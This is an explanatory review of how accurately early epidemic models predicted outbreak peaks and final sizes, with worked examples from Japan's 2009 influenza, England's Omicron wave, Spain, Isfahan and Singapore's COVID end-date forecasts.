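With Poisson noise, 20 more days of data made the forecasts several times more accurate, even though the data still ended 15 days before the peak. Over those 20 days, the share of the population infected rose from about 2% to 13%, enough to slow the growth visibly. With the stronger noise, the extra 20 days of data helped much less. Hossain and Alam note that real case counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the lower half of the table is probably the better guide to real outbreaks.

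The single-curve intervals missed the peak even when the forecast was good. With 80 days of data and Poisson noise, the ordinary SIR curve had an average error of only 6%, but its interval was only about 1% of the peak's height in width and almost always missed the peak. Allowing for parameter uncertainty does not fully solve the problem. Karami and colleagues fitted SIR and SEIR models to 500 simulated data sets for each combination of settings and built parameter intervals with the parametric bootstrap. With short windows and noisy counts, some of these intervals were fairly narrow and still missed the true value.

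At 60 days, the averaged forecast had a larger error than the ordinary SIR curve, even though that curve used the wrong order. The early data barely distinguished between the orders, so the average gave substantial weight to low ones, which predict large peaks. As Hossain and Alam acknowledge, the range of orders the forecaster allows acts as a prior.

### Which quantities can be learned first?

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much each new day of data adds to a forecaster's knowledge. Their measure compares the probability that a Bayesian fit gives to the true value u* of some quantity before and after it uses the data y:

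$$\delta_u=\mathrm{E}\left[\log P(u^*\mid y)-\log P(u^*)\right]$$

E denotes an average over many possible data sets. A value of 0 means the data added no information, and a value of 3 means the true value became about 20 times more probable. If the prior is flat and the posterior is bell-shaped, a value of 3 corresponds to a 95% interval about one-twentieth as wide as the prior's range.

The main example is a fast outbreak with β = 1.25 and γ = 0.2 per day, in which 60% of people are susceptible and 1% are infectious at the start. In the model, prevalence peaks around day 9, when 24% of the population is infectious. The simulated data are daily counts with a mean of 1,000 times the infectious share, or about 10 on the first day and 240 at the peak. The fit treats the factor of 1,000 and the initial 1% as known, and estimates β, γ and the initial susceptible share, S0, using wide, flat priors.

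Case and colleagues found that the information arrives in three phases. During exponential growth, the fit quickly narrows the parameters to combinations that give the right growth rate, βS0 − γ. In an earlier draft, they report that after five days of data the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than under the prior. The probabilities of the true values of the other quantities rose much less.

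As growth slows, the combinations that give the right peak size and timing become more probable. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true peak size and timing were each more than 20 times more probable than at the start. After the peak, the rate of decline gradually reveals γ, which rules out some of the remaining combinations of β and S0. R0 and the final size were harder to estimate than the peak, and from about day 20 the data had improved their estimates less than the estimate of γ, though more than the estimate of β, which improved least.

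This order makes sense because prevalence counts from the days around the peak give its height and date almost directly, while estimating R0 requires the fit to separate β from γ.

Later fits could do better just because longer windows contain more observations, so Case and colleagues spread a fixed number of observations evenly over windows of different lengths. They still learned least about β and R0 when all the observations came from before the peak. Increasing the number from 10 to 40 helped little in those short windows but considerably in longer ones. At least for these two quantities, more testing in the first weeks is therefore a poor substitute for data from later in the outbreak.

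### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Case and colleagues count peak size and timing among the easier quantities to learn, whereas Keeling and Dyson could not predict the peak reliably until it was close. Much of this difference comes from what each study treats as known. In Case and colleagues' test, a count of 100 means that about 10% of the population is infectious. Keeling and Dyson's fit has to allow for 100 admissions coming from either many mostly mild infections or a few mostly severe ones.

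Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026) proved in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* that knowing one more quantity removes this ambiguity in an SIR model with a known removal rate. If the forecaster knows the reporting fraction, the share of people already immune or the transmission rate, perfect case data determine the other two. The proof does not cover noisy data from the first weeks of an outbreak, when even a forecaster who knows the reporting fraction can estimate little more than the growth rate.

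Case and colleagues also assumed that the forecaster knows how many people were infectious at the start. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) examined that assumption for the SEIR model with four fitting methods, three of which use neural networks. All four methods yielded substantially less information about the parameters when the initial conditions were unknown, and using a more advanced method did not make up for the missing knowledge.

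The simulations also differ in their noise. Case and colleagues' outbreak follows a smooth, predetermined course, and only the counts vary at random. In Keeling and Dyson's simulations, chance also affects who is infected and when, and this randomness matters most while there are few cases.

The two studies also measure success differently. Keeling and Dyson compared the predicted peak with the true one. Case and colleagues compared the forecaster's knowledge with a very wide prior, and they found the twentyfold gain on the day of the peak, when a forecast is no longer of much use. In both studies, the data constrain the growth rate first, and constrain the peak only weakly until growth has slowed.

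Case and colleagues' main example was also a severe outbreak, which is easier to forecast. When they varied β and S0 and used data up to the day after each peak, the data from smaller outbreaks were generally less informative, even though these outbreaks took longer to peak and so supplied more days of data. For a quarter of the combinations, the true value of S0 was, on average, slightly less probable after fitting than under the prior. Case and colleagues infer that the more control measures reduce an outbreak, the harder it becomes to estimate the effect of those measures.

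## How far off were early peak forecasts in the 2009 influenza and Omicron waves?

Researchers can measure the same errors in a real outbreak only after it ends, by cutting the data off at successive past dates, refitting the model and comparing each prediction with what followed. Nishiura did this for Japan's 2009 influenza pandemic, and Keeling and Dyson did it for England's first Omicron wave, in the winter of 2021–22. In Japan, one prediction was more than a hundred times too high, and the prediction made with three more weeks of data was too low. In England, the mid-December fits gave a peak at least eight times too high, and most projections did not match the real peak until almost two weeks after it happened.

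### Japan, 2009

*Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model* (Nishiura, 2011) uses weekly estimates of how many people in Japan saw a doctor with influenza-like illness. The estimates are scaled up from reports by about 4,800 randomly chosen hospitals and clinics. Week 0 ended on 5 July 2009, and cases peaked in week 21, which ended on 29 November. Nishiura fitted the model to expanding windows of data that started at week 0 and ended at weeks 15, 18, 21 and 24.

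The model is a discrete-time relative of the SIR model with only two unknowns. One is S0, here a number of people rather than a share of the population. The other is the initial reproduction number, R_i, the average number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic. Nishiura fixed the generation time T_g, the interval between a person's infection and the infections they cause, at 2.7 days, a figure from contact tracing in the Netherlands. Each week's cases leave the susceptible pool, and the reproduction number falls in proportion:

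$$R_k=R_i\,\frac{S_{k-1}}{S_0},\qquad r_k=\frac{\ln R_k}{T_g}$$

Here S_{k−1} is the number of people still susceptible at the end of the previous week, R_k is the reproduction number in week k and r_k is the daily growth rate. If the growth rate barely changes between two weeks, expected cases multiply by about $R_k^{7/2.7}$ from one week to the next, so an R_k of 1.14 means growth of about 40% a week. The full model also allows the growth rate to change between weeks and treats each weekly count as a Poisson variable. Nishiura estimated S0 and R_i by maximum likelihood. As in the SIR model, growth stops when R_k reaches 1, which here happens after a share 1 − 1/R_i of the pool has been infected.

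The table gives Nishiura's estimates with their 95% confidence intervals. The last row uses the whole epidemic.

| Data up to | R_i | S0 | Predicted peak, cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 15 (18 October) | 1.14 (0.88–1.40) | 11.3 billion (0–25.7 trillion) | 230–283 million |
| Week 18 (8 November) | 1.18 (1.10–1.28) | 39.1 million (21.8–74.1 million) | 1.2–1.9 million |
| Week 21 (29 November) | 1.15 (1.07–1.21) | 75.4 million (0–222.5 million) | Peak week |
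| Week 24 (20 December) | 1.15 (1.09–1.20) | 71.6 million (54.0–110.4 million) | Peak already past |
| Week 44 (9 May) | 1.13 (1.09–1.18) | 83.4 million (66.4–114.9 million) | Peak already past |

The paper shows the height of the observed peak only in a graph. In *インフルエンザ定点報告について* (2009), a bulletin on the same surveillance system, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare estimated that there were about 1.64 million patients in study week 19. Cases rose further over the next two weeks.

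### Why the week-15 fit failed

The fit to week 15 got the reproduction number almost exactly right but put S0 at 94 times the population of Japan, which is more than the population of the world. This estimate of S0 was 136 times the one from the whole epidemic. Because predicted peak height is proportional to S0, this accounts for nearly all of the error in the peak.

The fit used counts up to week 15, which showed no sign of a limit. WAM's *インフルエンザ定点当たり報告数推移* (2009), a table of the surveillance figures, shows that cases per reporting site rose by 37% in the last week of the window, then by 39% and 35% in the next two weeks.

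The growth rate probably even rose within the week-15 window. Omori and Nishiura (2011), in *Theoretical basis to measure the impact of short-lasting control*, analysed the same epidemic and estimated that the reproduction number was about 5% lower during the summer school holiday than after schools reopened in September. The confidence interval for the difference included zero, though they considered the effect marginally significant. The window covers both periods. A model with a constant R_i and a shrinking susceptible pool can't reproduce a rising growth rate. The closest it can get is a constant growth rate, so fitting it pushes the estimate of S0 upwards without limit.

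The confidence interval for S0 runs from zero to 25.7 trillion, so the estimate is very uncertain. The interval for the total number of cases leaves out that uncertainty because the calculation holds S0 at its fitted value. It therefore runs only from 2.58 to 2.77 billion, about 4% either side of the estimate.

Nishiura then repeated the week-15 fit with S0 fixed at 83.4 million, the estimate from the whole epidemic. The average weekly error fell from 66.3 million cases to 126,000. Forecasters in October could not have known that value, but they did know Japan's population. Capping S0 at roughly that figure, about 120 million, brought the error down to 296,000. These errors are averaged over 44 weeks, including the weeks used for fitting, so they somewhat understate the forecast error. An error of 296,000 is still large when the average weekly count was about 460,000. If the capped fit put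 S0 at its upper limit, as seems likely, the model's equations give a peak of a little under three million cases a week, which is still too high but no longer absurd. As Nishiura notes, the cap assumes that everyone in Japan was susceptible and took part in the epidemic.

### Why the week-18 fit was too low

Three weeks later, the fitted pool of susceptible people had shrunk by a factor of 289. Cases per reporting site had just dipped from 33.28 to 32.76 after months of growth, and in the model such a dip can occur only when susceptible people run short.

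With the fitted R_i of 1.18 and susceptible pool of 39.1 million, growth stops after about 6.0 million cases. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare put the cumulative total at 5.85 million by study week 17. The week-18 fit therefore implied that the epidemic had already peaked, about three weeks too early. The next week, the count rose to 35.15 per site.

The dip also came partly from combining cases from regions at different stages. In WAM's figures, cases had been falling for two weeks in Hokkaido but were still rising in Miyagi. A model of one well-mixed population cannot represent such regional differences.

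Nishiura judged that the week-18 forecast had the right general shape but ran below the later counts. Its average error of 190,000 cases a week was still a large improvement. But its confidence interval for S0, 21.8 to 74.1 million, excludes the final estimate of 83.4 million, which the useless week-15 interval included. The paper's table lists a total of 57.3 million cases for the week-18 fit, which must be a mistake because it exceeds the fitted pool of susceptible people. The paper's final-size formula gives about 11.3 million, consistent with the paper's remark that this fit underestimated the observed total of 20.3 million.

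From week 21 the observed counts fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, and the average error dropped to about 60,000. By then the data included the peak, so only the decline remained to be forecast. The interval for S0 at week 21 still ran from zero to 222.5 million.

Nishiura observes that 83.4 million is 69.5% of the Japanese population and agrees well with an antibody survey. That agreement deserves some caution because the model counts every infection as a patient who saw a doctor. Its S0 therefore corresponds to the true susceptible pool multiplied by the fraction of infections observed. If only half of infections had led to a doctor's visit, the true pool would have to be 167 million people, well above the population of Japan.

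### England, December 2021: the projections given to government

Scientists first detected the Omicron variant in the UK in late November 2021, when infections with the older Delta variant were roughly steady. On 8 December the government moved to "Plan B", which included working from home where possible and wearing masks in most indoor public places. Groups at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick supplied much of the modelling. Their results went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers.

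The observed peak was 2,370 hospital admissions in England on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Covid hospital admissions fall below 1,000 for first time*. The table lists some of the projections that Keeling and Dyson later collected, with 95% ranges in brackets where reported. "Severity" means the risk that an infection leads to hospital admission, compared with Delta.

| SAGE meeting | Model | Assumptions | Peak admissions per day |
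|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December | LSHTM | Optimistic, no new controls | 1,500–3,700 |
| 16 December | LSHTM | Pessimistic, no new controls | 5,000–10,000 |
| 16 December | Warwick | 20% severity, strict controls | 1,500 (590–3,700) |
| 16 December | Warwick | 100% severity, limited controls | 25,000 (17,000–43,000) |
| 23 December | LSHTM | Optimistic | 4,000–7,000 |
| 23 December | LSHTM | Most pessimistic | 9,000–18,000 |
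| 23 December | Warwick | 50% severity, Plan B only | 13,600 (9,300–21,300) |
| 23 December | Warwick | 50% severity, strongest controls | 1,850 (1,200–3,200) |

Several of these ranges contain the eventual peak of 2,370. Among the scenarios without new controls, LSHTM's optimistic case of 16 December came closest. A week later, LSHTM raised its optimistic range to 4,000–7,000, which no longer included the peak. The group had refined its model in the meantime, so new data may not be the only reason for the change.

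Warwick's strongest-controls scenario also came close, but it assumed a short lockdown that the government never imposed. It matched because people reduced their contacts anyway and other assumptions in the model were too pessimistic. The ranges in the Warwick scenarios of 16 December alone run from 590 to 43,000 admissions a day, so few outcomes would have fallen outside them. Keeling and Dyson acknowledge that the difficulty was choosing among the scenarios. They add that the alternative assumptions, some of which turned out to match the data closely, were largely supplementary at the time and were not fully included in the main results.

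The official advice was more cautious than the highest projections. In early December, the *SAGE 98 minutes* described the scale of the wave as highly uncertain but said a peak above 1,000 to 2,000 Omicron admissions a day was highly likely, which proved correct. The *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021), from 16 December, give a peak of at least 3,000 a day under Plan B. A government briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts the modelling groups' consensus at 3,000 to 10,000 a day. The actual peak was about a fifth below 3,000.

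The SAGE meeting of 16 December also forecast that admissions would probably be between 1,000 and 2,000 a day by the end of the year. The actual figure on 29 December was slightly higher, so the same advice underestimated admissions two weeks ahead but overestimated the peak, which arrived within those two weeks.

### What the Warwick projection assumed

The 13,600 figure comes from *Short-term Projections based on Early Omicron Variant Dynamics in England* (Keeling, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021). SAGE members could read this University of Warwick paper at their meeting of 23 December but did not discuss it, according to the government's note on the paper (2021).

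Its model had 21 age groups and seven regions, and it tracked vaccination and waning immunity. Omicron's growth rate was the only thing the team could estimate well from the data. They assumed that Omicron had the same generation time as Delta, so they had to make it 3.18 times as transmissible to match the observed growth. That implies a very high R0, and so a very large wave. They also calculated that if the generation time were half as long, the peak would be roughly half as high after recalibration to the same growth rate.

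Severity mattered just as much, since admissions scale directly with it. With Plan B alone, the projected peak was about 27,000 admissions a day at Delta's severity and 13,600 at half that severity. At a tenth of Delta's severity, the paper still described a peak above 1,500 as highly likely.

In a separate paper dated 22 December, *Warwick Omicron Modelling*, Dyson and Keeling (2021) warned that the Plan B scenario was probably an overestimate, because people were likely to become more careful as infections rose, whatever the rules. They said current models could not predict such changes. SAGE had noted on 16 December that people were already adopting safer behaviour, but judged that this was unlikely to avert a large wave of admissions on its own.

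### The refits every five days

For the retrospective study, Keeling and Dyson refitted the Warwick model repeatedly, using data up to cutoff dates five days apart from 7 December to 16 January. They had complete records, which nobody had during the wave. Reports normally ran a few days behind, and the automated data feeds stopped from 18 December to 5 January. The refits therefore show what the method could have done with better data than was available at the time.

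They compared two versions of the model. In the simpler one, Omicron differed from Delta only in its transmission rate, which was fitted to the data. The fuller version, which they used from late December, also estimated Omicron's latent and infectious periods, its risk of hospital admission and how far it escaped existing immunity. Both versions estimated a weekly level of precautionary behaviour and limited how much it could change from week to week.

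The Delta-like version matched the data up to mid-December well and predicted more than 20,000 admissions a day and a wave that would infect over half the population. Its predicted peak began to fall once the data from 22 December were included and kept falling, but was always far too high. Admissions did not visibly depart from its projections until 6 January. Keeling and Dyson note that even then, unusual mixing over Christmas and New Year could have explained the gap.

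The fuller version's predicted peak also fell with each refit. The highest daily count came on 29 December, but most of this version's projections did not capture the true peak until 11 January, 13 days later. By 16 January, all of them did. The peak was hard to recognise at the time because admissions stayed on a plateau. They were still 5% higher on 9 January than a week earlier (NHS Providers, 2022).

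The simpler version had an advantage early on because it had to estimate only one new number, which it could do from the growth data. But it could not correct a wrong assumption about the infectious period or severity, however much data arrived. The fuller version could, but only once the data were strong enough to outweigh its priors, which for the risk of hospital admission took until 11 January. The fuller version's final estimate of that risk was 49% of Delta's, with a 95% interval from 34% to 64%. The December projection of 13,600 had assumed almost exactly this severity and was still nearly six times too high.

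### The change in growth around 13 December

Keeling and Dyson found a large part of the explanation in test results. A widely used PCR test failed to detect one viral gene, the S gene, in this form of Omicron but detected it in Delta. The share of positive tests without the S gene therefore tracked the share of infections due to Omicron, p. In a two-variant SIR model, before many susceptible people have been infected,

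$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=(r_O-r_D)(t-\tau)$$

where r_O and r_D are the growth rates of Omicron and Delta and τ is the date on which each causes half of infections. The left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line, and its slope is Omicron's growth advantage. Using a share also removes much of the distortion from reporting delays, provided that they affect both variants alike.

The slope was about 0.4 per day in early December and about 0.2 later in the month. Keeling and Dyson estimated a separate date for the change in each of England's seven health regions, and all seven fell on about 13 December. A model with a single shared date described the data better than one with separate dates. London's wave was more than two days ahead of the rest of the country's, so if a shortage of susceptible people had caused the slowdown, London should have slowed first. The shared date instead suggests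 a national change in behaviour, though its cause can't be determined from the data. Possible causes include Plan B, more frequent home testing and reduced mixing before Christmas.

In the simple SIR model with a seven-day infectious period and half the population susceptible, lowering the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2 per day cuts peak incidence from 4.4% to 1.9% of the population per day. The real effect may have been larger, because the slope measures only the difference between the variants' growth rates, and reducing contacts slows both variants. If Delta was steady and both variants had a seven-day infectious period, halving contacts would reduce Omicron's growth advantage over Delta from 0.4 to 0.2 per day, but would reduce its own growth rate from 0.4 to about 0.13.

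Forecasters had little chance to measure this in time. The December Warwick paper, which used test data up to 13 December, noted that Omicron's growth might have slowed slightly but could not rule out reporting delays as the cause. The *SAGE 101 minutes* (2021) describe an apparent slowing by 23 December that might have reflected changes in mixing or had other causes, with cases in most of the country still doubling every two to three days. Keeling and Dyson write that when restrictions were lifted earlier in 2021, modellers had needed at least four weeks of data to measure the effect of a change in controls. Omicron admissions peaked 16 days after the Warwick paper's test data ended.

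### How much of the error came from each assumption?

Keeling and Dyson give four reasons why the peak was lower than the early projections: shorter latent and infectious periods, lower severity, faster booster vaccination and, arguably most important, changed behaviour.

Boosters can explain little of the error in the 13,600 projection. The projection already assumed six million doses a week, or about 860,000 a day, close to the highest rate the campaign reached. It also assumed half of Delta's severity. Halving the generation time as well, a bigger change than the later fits supported, would have lowered the projected peak to about 6,800, still nearly three times the actual peak.

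Keeling and Dyson also ran the model with their final estimates of Omicron's characteristics but without the increase in precautionary behaviour during December. This produced an outbreak of around 27,000 (95% interval 20,000 to 44,000), apparently in peak admissions a day. That is higher than the December projection at a similar severity, which had allowed for Plan B. Even a forecaster who knew Omicron's severity, infectious period and immune escape in early December would have overestimated the peak more than tenfold if they had expected people to go on mixing as before.

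## What happens to the forecast when behaviour or policy changes during the outbreak?

England's Omicron wave slowed in mid-December 2021, probably because people changed their behaviour. In an SIR model with constant rates, only growing immunity can slow an epidemic. If the model is fitted to a slowdown caused by a lockdown, it therefore predicts a lasting decline, even though the real decline may end as soon as restrictions are lifted.

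In the earlier example of a city of ten million people, with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 per day, about 100,000 people have been infected by day 80. Suppose everyone then cuts their contacts by two-thirds. The transmission rate drops to 0.07, the same as the removal rate, and the number of infectious people stops rising. In a constant-rate model with an R0 of 3, this happens only after two-thirds of the susceptible pool has been infected. If the forecaster estimates the pool size from the data, the result will therefore be roughly 150,000 people, and the model will predict about 40,000 more infections before the outbreak ends. But 9.9 million people are still susceptible, and if contacts return to normal, infections will again grow at almost 0.14 per day.

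Fixing the susceptible population at ten million avoids that error, but the model then produces almost no slowdown in growth when only 1% of people have been infected. Fitting it to a slowdown can only lower its constant growth rate, which delays the predicted peak without removing it.

### Similar early growth, different final sizes

Behaviour can also change gradually, without a government order. In *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2018) compared a simple SIR model with versions in which people reduce their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. The outbreaks grew at nearly the same speed at first, but those with behaviour change ended with far fewer cases.

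A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the transmission rate falls as the removed share R grows:

$$\beta(R)=\beta_0e^{-kR}$$

The constant k measures how strongly people respond, and k = 0 gives the ordinary SIR model. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R, as in the derivation of the peak formula, gives an equation for the final size A when everyone is susceptible at the start:

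$$\ln(1-A)=-\frac{R_0}{k}\left(1-e^{-kA}\right)$$

The table uses the same city, with β0 = 0.21 and γ = 0.07. Contacts halve when 7% of the population has been removed if k = 10, and when 3.5% has been removed if k = 20.

| Response (k) | Growth rate when 0.1% have been infected | Peak prevalence | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 per day | 30% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.139 per day | 7.3% | 24% |
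| 20 | 0.138 per day | 4.0% | 13% |

No surveillance system could tell these growth rates apart, yet the final sizes differ by a factor of seven.

A constant-rate model can forecast well for the wrong reason. In the middle row, the growth rate has dropped to 0.131 per day by the time 1% of people have been infected. A constant-rate model with the same initial growth and removal rates matches that drop if its susceptible pool is 24% of the population. It then predicts a peak prevalence of 7.1% and a final size of 22%, both close to the truth. The forecast holds as long as people stay careful. But by the end of the outbreak, the model has almost no susceptible people left, while 76% of the city is still susceptible. If people go back to their old habits, each case will again infect more than two others.

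Eksin and colleagues also tested whether regular updates would correct the error, using a Kalman filter, which adjusts a model's state each time a new observation arrives. When the simulated outbreak included behaviour change, the simple SIR model kept predicting poorly despite the updates, while the model with behaviour change recovered from its initial errors.

The outcome depends on what people respond to as well as how strongly they respond. In the example, people respond to the whole outbreak so far, so they remain cautious. If they respond only to current cases or deaths, they relax as the wave recedes, and the outbreak cannot end for good until S has fallen below 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, this behaviour can reduce the final size from 94% to 67% at best.

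*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fits four SEIR-type models to data from the first COVID-19 wave in 19 American states and the District of Columbia. One model keeps transmission constant, and in the other three transmission falls as people respond to rising daily deaths. Each of those three fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant-rate curves fell too quickly after the peak, whereas real deaths usually rose sharply and declined slowly.

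The constant-rate model also gave a lower R0 in all 20 places and a larger final size. Compared with the version that fitted best overall, the typical gap was 1.26 in R0 and three percentage points in final size. Both errors have the same cause, although they look contradictory. The model fits a single transmission rate to the early weeks, when people mixed normally, and the later weeks, when they did not, so the rate is too low for the early weeks. Because that rate never falls, more people must be infected before the modelled wave ends. Pant and colleagues reproduced both errors in simulated data and proved that, for a given R0, behaviour change of this kind can never increase the final size.

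The fits covered 123 days and used only places with a clear peak and decline. The constant-rate model therefore gave a wrong estimate of how contagious the virus was even when fitted to the whole wave. A forecaster working before the peak doesn't yet have data from the slow decline, which helped to reveal the role of behaviour.

### Spain, March 2020

Putting behaviour into the model does not by itself make the peak predictable. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a compartment C to the SIR model for susceptible people who are confined at home and cannot be infected. In shares of the population, the equations are

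$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI-qS+pC,\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=qS-pC,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I$$

People enter confinement at the rate q and leave it at the rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. While few people have been infected, the share still exposed to the virus t days after confinement begins is

$$S(t)=\frac{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}{p+q}$$

If susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, the share who are unconfined starts at 1 and settles at p/(p + q). If R0p/(p + q) is below 1, confinement brings the epidemic to a peak and then shrinks it. If it is above 1, infections slow down for a while and then resume exponential growth at a lower rate, until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it. The case curve bends in both situations, so a bend alone does not show that a lockdown is strong enough to shrink the epidemic.

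Below the threshold, the peak arrives when βS(t) equals γ, which gives

$$t_{\text{max}}=\frac{1}{p+q}\ln\left(\frac{\beta q}{\gamma(p+q)-\beta p}\right)$$

The date of the peak goes to infinity as the denominator approaches zero, so a tiny change in p near the threshold can delay the peak by months or prevent it.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases, recoveries and deaths up to 29 March 2020. They took 11 March, when schools and universities closed, as the start of confinement. The model matched the data well, but confinement produced a peak in only 26% of the parameter sets drawn from the posterior and slowed the epidemic without producing a peak in the other 74%. The 95% range for future active cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

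The median estimates (β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day) show why the data could not establish whether the epidemic would peak. With these values, the exposed share had dropped to 36% by 29 March and was heading for 10%, while a peak required it to fall below 5%. The forecast thus depended on where the decline would level off, and the data ended long before that point. Reducing p from 0.007 to 0.001 would make the epidemic peak in early May instead of continuing to grow, yet it would lower active cases on 29 March by only 8%, and slight changes to β or q could offset most of that difference.

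These rates imply an infectious period of 48 days and an R0 of 20. Both values are this high because "active cases" included everyone the authorities had not yet recorded as recovered or dead, so the rates should not be taken literally. Castro and colleagues describe the parameters of such fits as effective values, which need not match direct measurements.

Active cases peaked around 18 April. This does not refute the 26% forecast, both because events with that probability often happen and because the policy changed. On 30 March, the day after the cut-off date, Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The forecast concerned the first lockdown, and nobody can observe what that lockdown would have achieved alone. Castro and colleagues think that the stricter measures may have played an important role and that the low probability of a peak justified them.

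Some models would have given a confident forecast from the same data because their equations guarantee that the epidemic ends. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model in which quarantined people never return to the susceptible group, so even the weakest quarantine eventually stops the epidemic. The logistic curve and the similar Gompertz curve also have to level off. Fitting either one to a slowing outbreak will always produce a peak, because neither can represent growth that slows and then continues.

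### Exact data and longer windows

Castro and colleagues then asked whether better data would have helped. They generated complete, noise-free observations using the median parameters for Spain and fitted the model to the growth phase. The predictions still varied widely. Although the true parameters meant that confinement would fail, the fit gave it a 3% chance of success. They concluded that poor data are not the cause of the unpredictability.

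That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The observations were exact, but the fitting method did not assume this. It estimated the size of the noise, starting from a prior that in practice rules out very small values. Because of that prior, the method still assumes an error of about 2.6% in each day's count, even with 30 days of perfect data. The test therefore shows that errors of two or three per cent are enough to make the medium-term forecast unreliable. This is still worrying, because few case counts are that accurate.

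Castro and colleagues refitted the model with more and more days of data and found that the 95% range sometimes widened as the window grew, for both the Spanish data and the noise-free data. One likely reason is that a longer window can add uncertainty as well as observations. Before confinement starts, the data contain no information about p and q. Once the curve begins to bend, the fit has to allow for confinement either succeeding or failing, and these outcomes lead to very different epidemic courses.

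The forecasts remained uncertain even after the peak. Castro and colleagues refitted the model with data up to 18 April and again up to 9 May. The fits looked better than those from before the peak, but the real counts departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the predicted date for active cases to fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. By July, new cases in Spain had reached a long plateau.

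### Isfahan, April 2020

Another way to deal with changing behaviour is to give each period its own reproduction number and then forecast several scenarios. *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* (Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues, 2021) did this for most of Isfahan province in Iran, an area of about 4.6 million people. It used hospital admissions and deaths from 14 February to 11 April 2020, and assumed that 21% of infections led to admission.

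The best fit used R0 values of 1.0165, 1.0060, 1.0040 and 1.0085 in turn, each for about two weeks. Moein and colleagues note that the changes agreed with reports of city traffic. They then projected three scenarios. In the worst, people returned to their normal routines and R0 rose back to 1.0165, its value before anyone took precautions.

| Scenario | R0 from 28 April | Total hospitalised | Predicted end |
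|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0050 | 12,969 | 10 June |
| Feasible | 1.0095 | 14,902 | 18 July |
| Bad | 1.0165 | 22,175 | 15 August |

In the model, a second peak was unlikely even in the bad scenario. The feasible scenario matched daily admissions well until mid-June. A larger and longer wave began in early July, and by 22 October the total had reached 43,293, almost twice the worst projection. The paper labels this figure total infections, but its data are hospital admissions.

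Moein and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure, among them social gatherings, travel between regions and reinfection. The R0 values are enough to explain it. In an SIR model with constant rates, the final size satisfies ln(1 − A) = −R0A, and when R0 is just above 1 the solution is approximately

$$A\approx2(R_0-1)$$

An R0 of 1.0165 therefore gives a final size of about 3.2%, whereas an R0 of 2 would give 80%. Even if the highest of the four values had applied throughout, the model would have produced only about 31,000 hospital admissions, so it could not have reached 43,293 in any of the scenarios.

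The same values also rule out a second wave. With an R0 of 1.0165, infections start to decline once 1.6% of the population is immune. By the end of the bad scenario just over 2% had been infected, so in the model the province had already reached herd immunity and a return to normal life could not restart the epidemic.

An R0 close to 1 can match a fast-growing outbreak if γ is large enough, because the early growth rate in a fully susceptible population is γ(R0 − 1). But if infections double every week, an R0 of 1.0165 requires an implausibly short infectious period of about four hours. Some of the fits to New York's early cases had the same flaw. Letting R0 vary from one fortnight to the next did not help in Isfahan, because every fitted value was implausibly low.

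Moein and colleagues tested their scenarios against later data but kept the fitting window and its cut-off date fixed, so their study gives no direct evidence on how the forecast would have changed as data arrived. It does show that a model can follow admissions for two months past its cut-off date and still be wrong about how many people remain susceptible. They found similar failures elsewhere. One extended SIR model predicted that Italy's epidemic would end in August 2020 with 182,051 cases, but a second wave in October took the total above 700,000.

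### Singapore's daily end dates

On 18 April 2020, a laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design launched a website that predicted when COVID-19 would end in different countries. *When Will COVID-19 End* (Luo, 2020) explains that the laboratory refitted an SIR model to each country's cumulative cases every day and published the predicted dates on which the country would reach 97%, 99% and 100% of its expected total. The laboratory left out countries where the model fitted poorly.

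The dates attracted wide attention. YugaTech (2020) reported one version, in which the world would reach 97% of its cases on 30 May, 99% on 17 June and 100% on 2 December. Must Share News' *SUTD Students Predict Covid-19 Will End In July For Singapore* gave 8 December as the world's end date, based on a fit from a different day. Each fitted curve had a single wave followed by a permanent decline, as a constant-rate SIR model requires.

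In *CoViD-19 may not end as predicted by the SIR model*, a letter to *The BMJ*, Merchant (2020) objected that cases in Britain, Italy, Spain, the United States and several other countries were falling more slowly than they had risen, so the outbreaks could end much later than predicted. Pant and colleagues later found the same slow decline in American deaths. An article in *The Financial Express* argued that publishing the predicted end dates seemed unethical, even with the site's disclaimers, because most readers lacked the scientific background to judge the predictions.

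In *Predictive Monitoring of COVID-19* (2020), a draft dated 11 May, Luo argues that predictions should change when policy and behaviour change, and that these changes are useful information. Luo says the predicted dates were never meant to be accurate. On 21 April, for example, the model put Singapore's peak on 1 May. A week later, the refitted curve had already peaked. Over the same week, Italy's predicted end dates moved later. Luo suggests that stricter measures and greater caution after Singapore extended its partial lockdown on 21 April may have changed its curve, and that a slight relaxation may have changed Italy's.

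Luo also proposed a measure of "volatility", the standard deviation of the end dates predicted over the last five days. On 7 May it was low for Switzerland and very high for Singapore. Luo chose not to publish confidence intervals, arguing that the future was not a fixed target and that this kind of uncertainty cannot be quantified. A journal version was published as *Forecasting COVID-19 pandemic* (2021).

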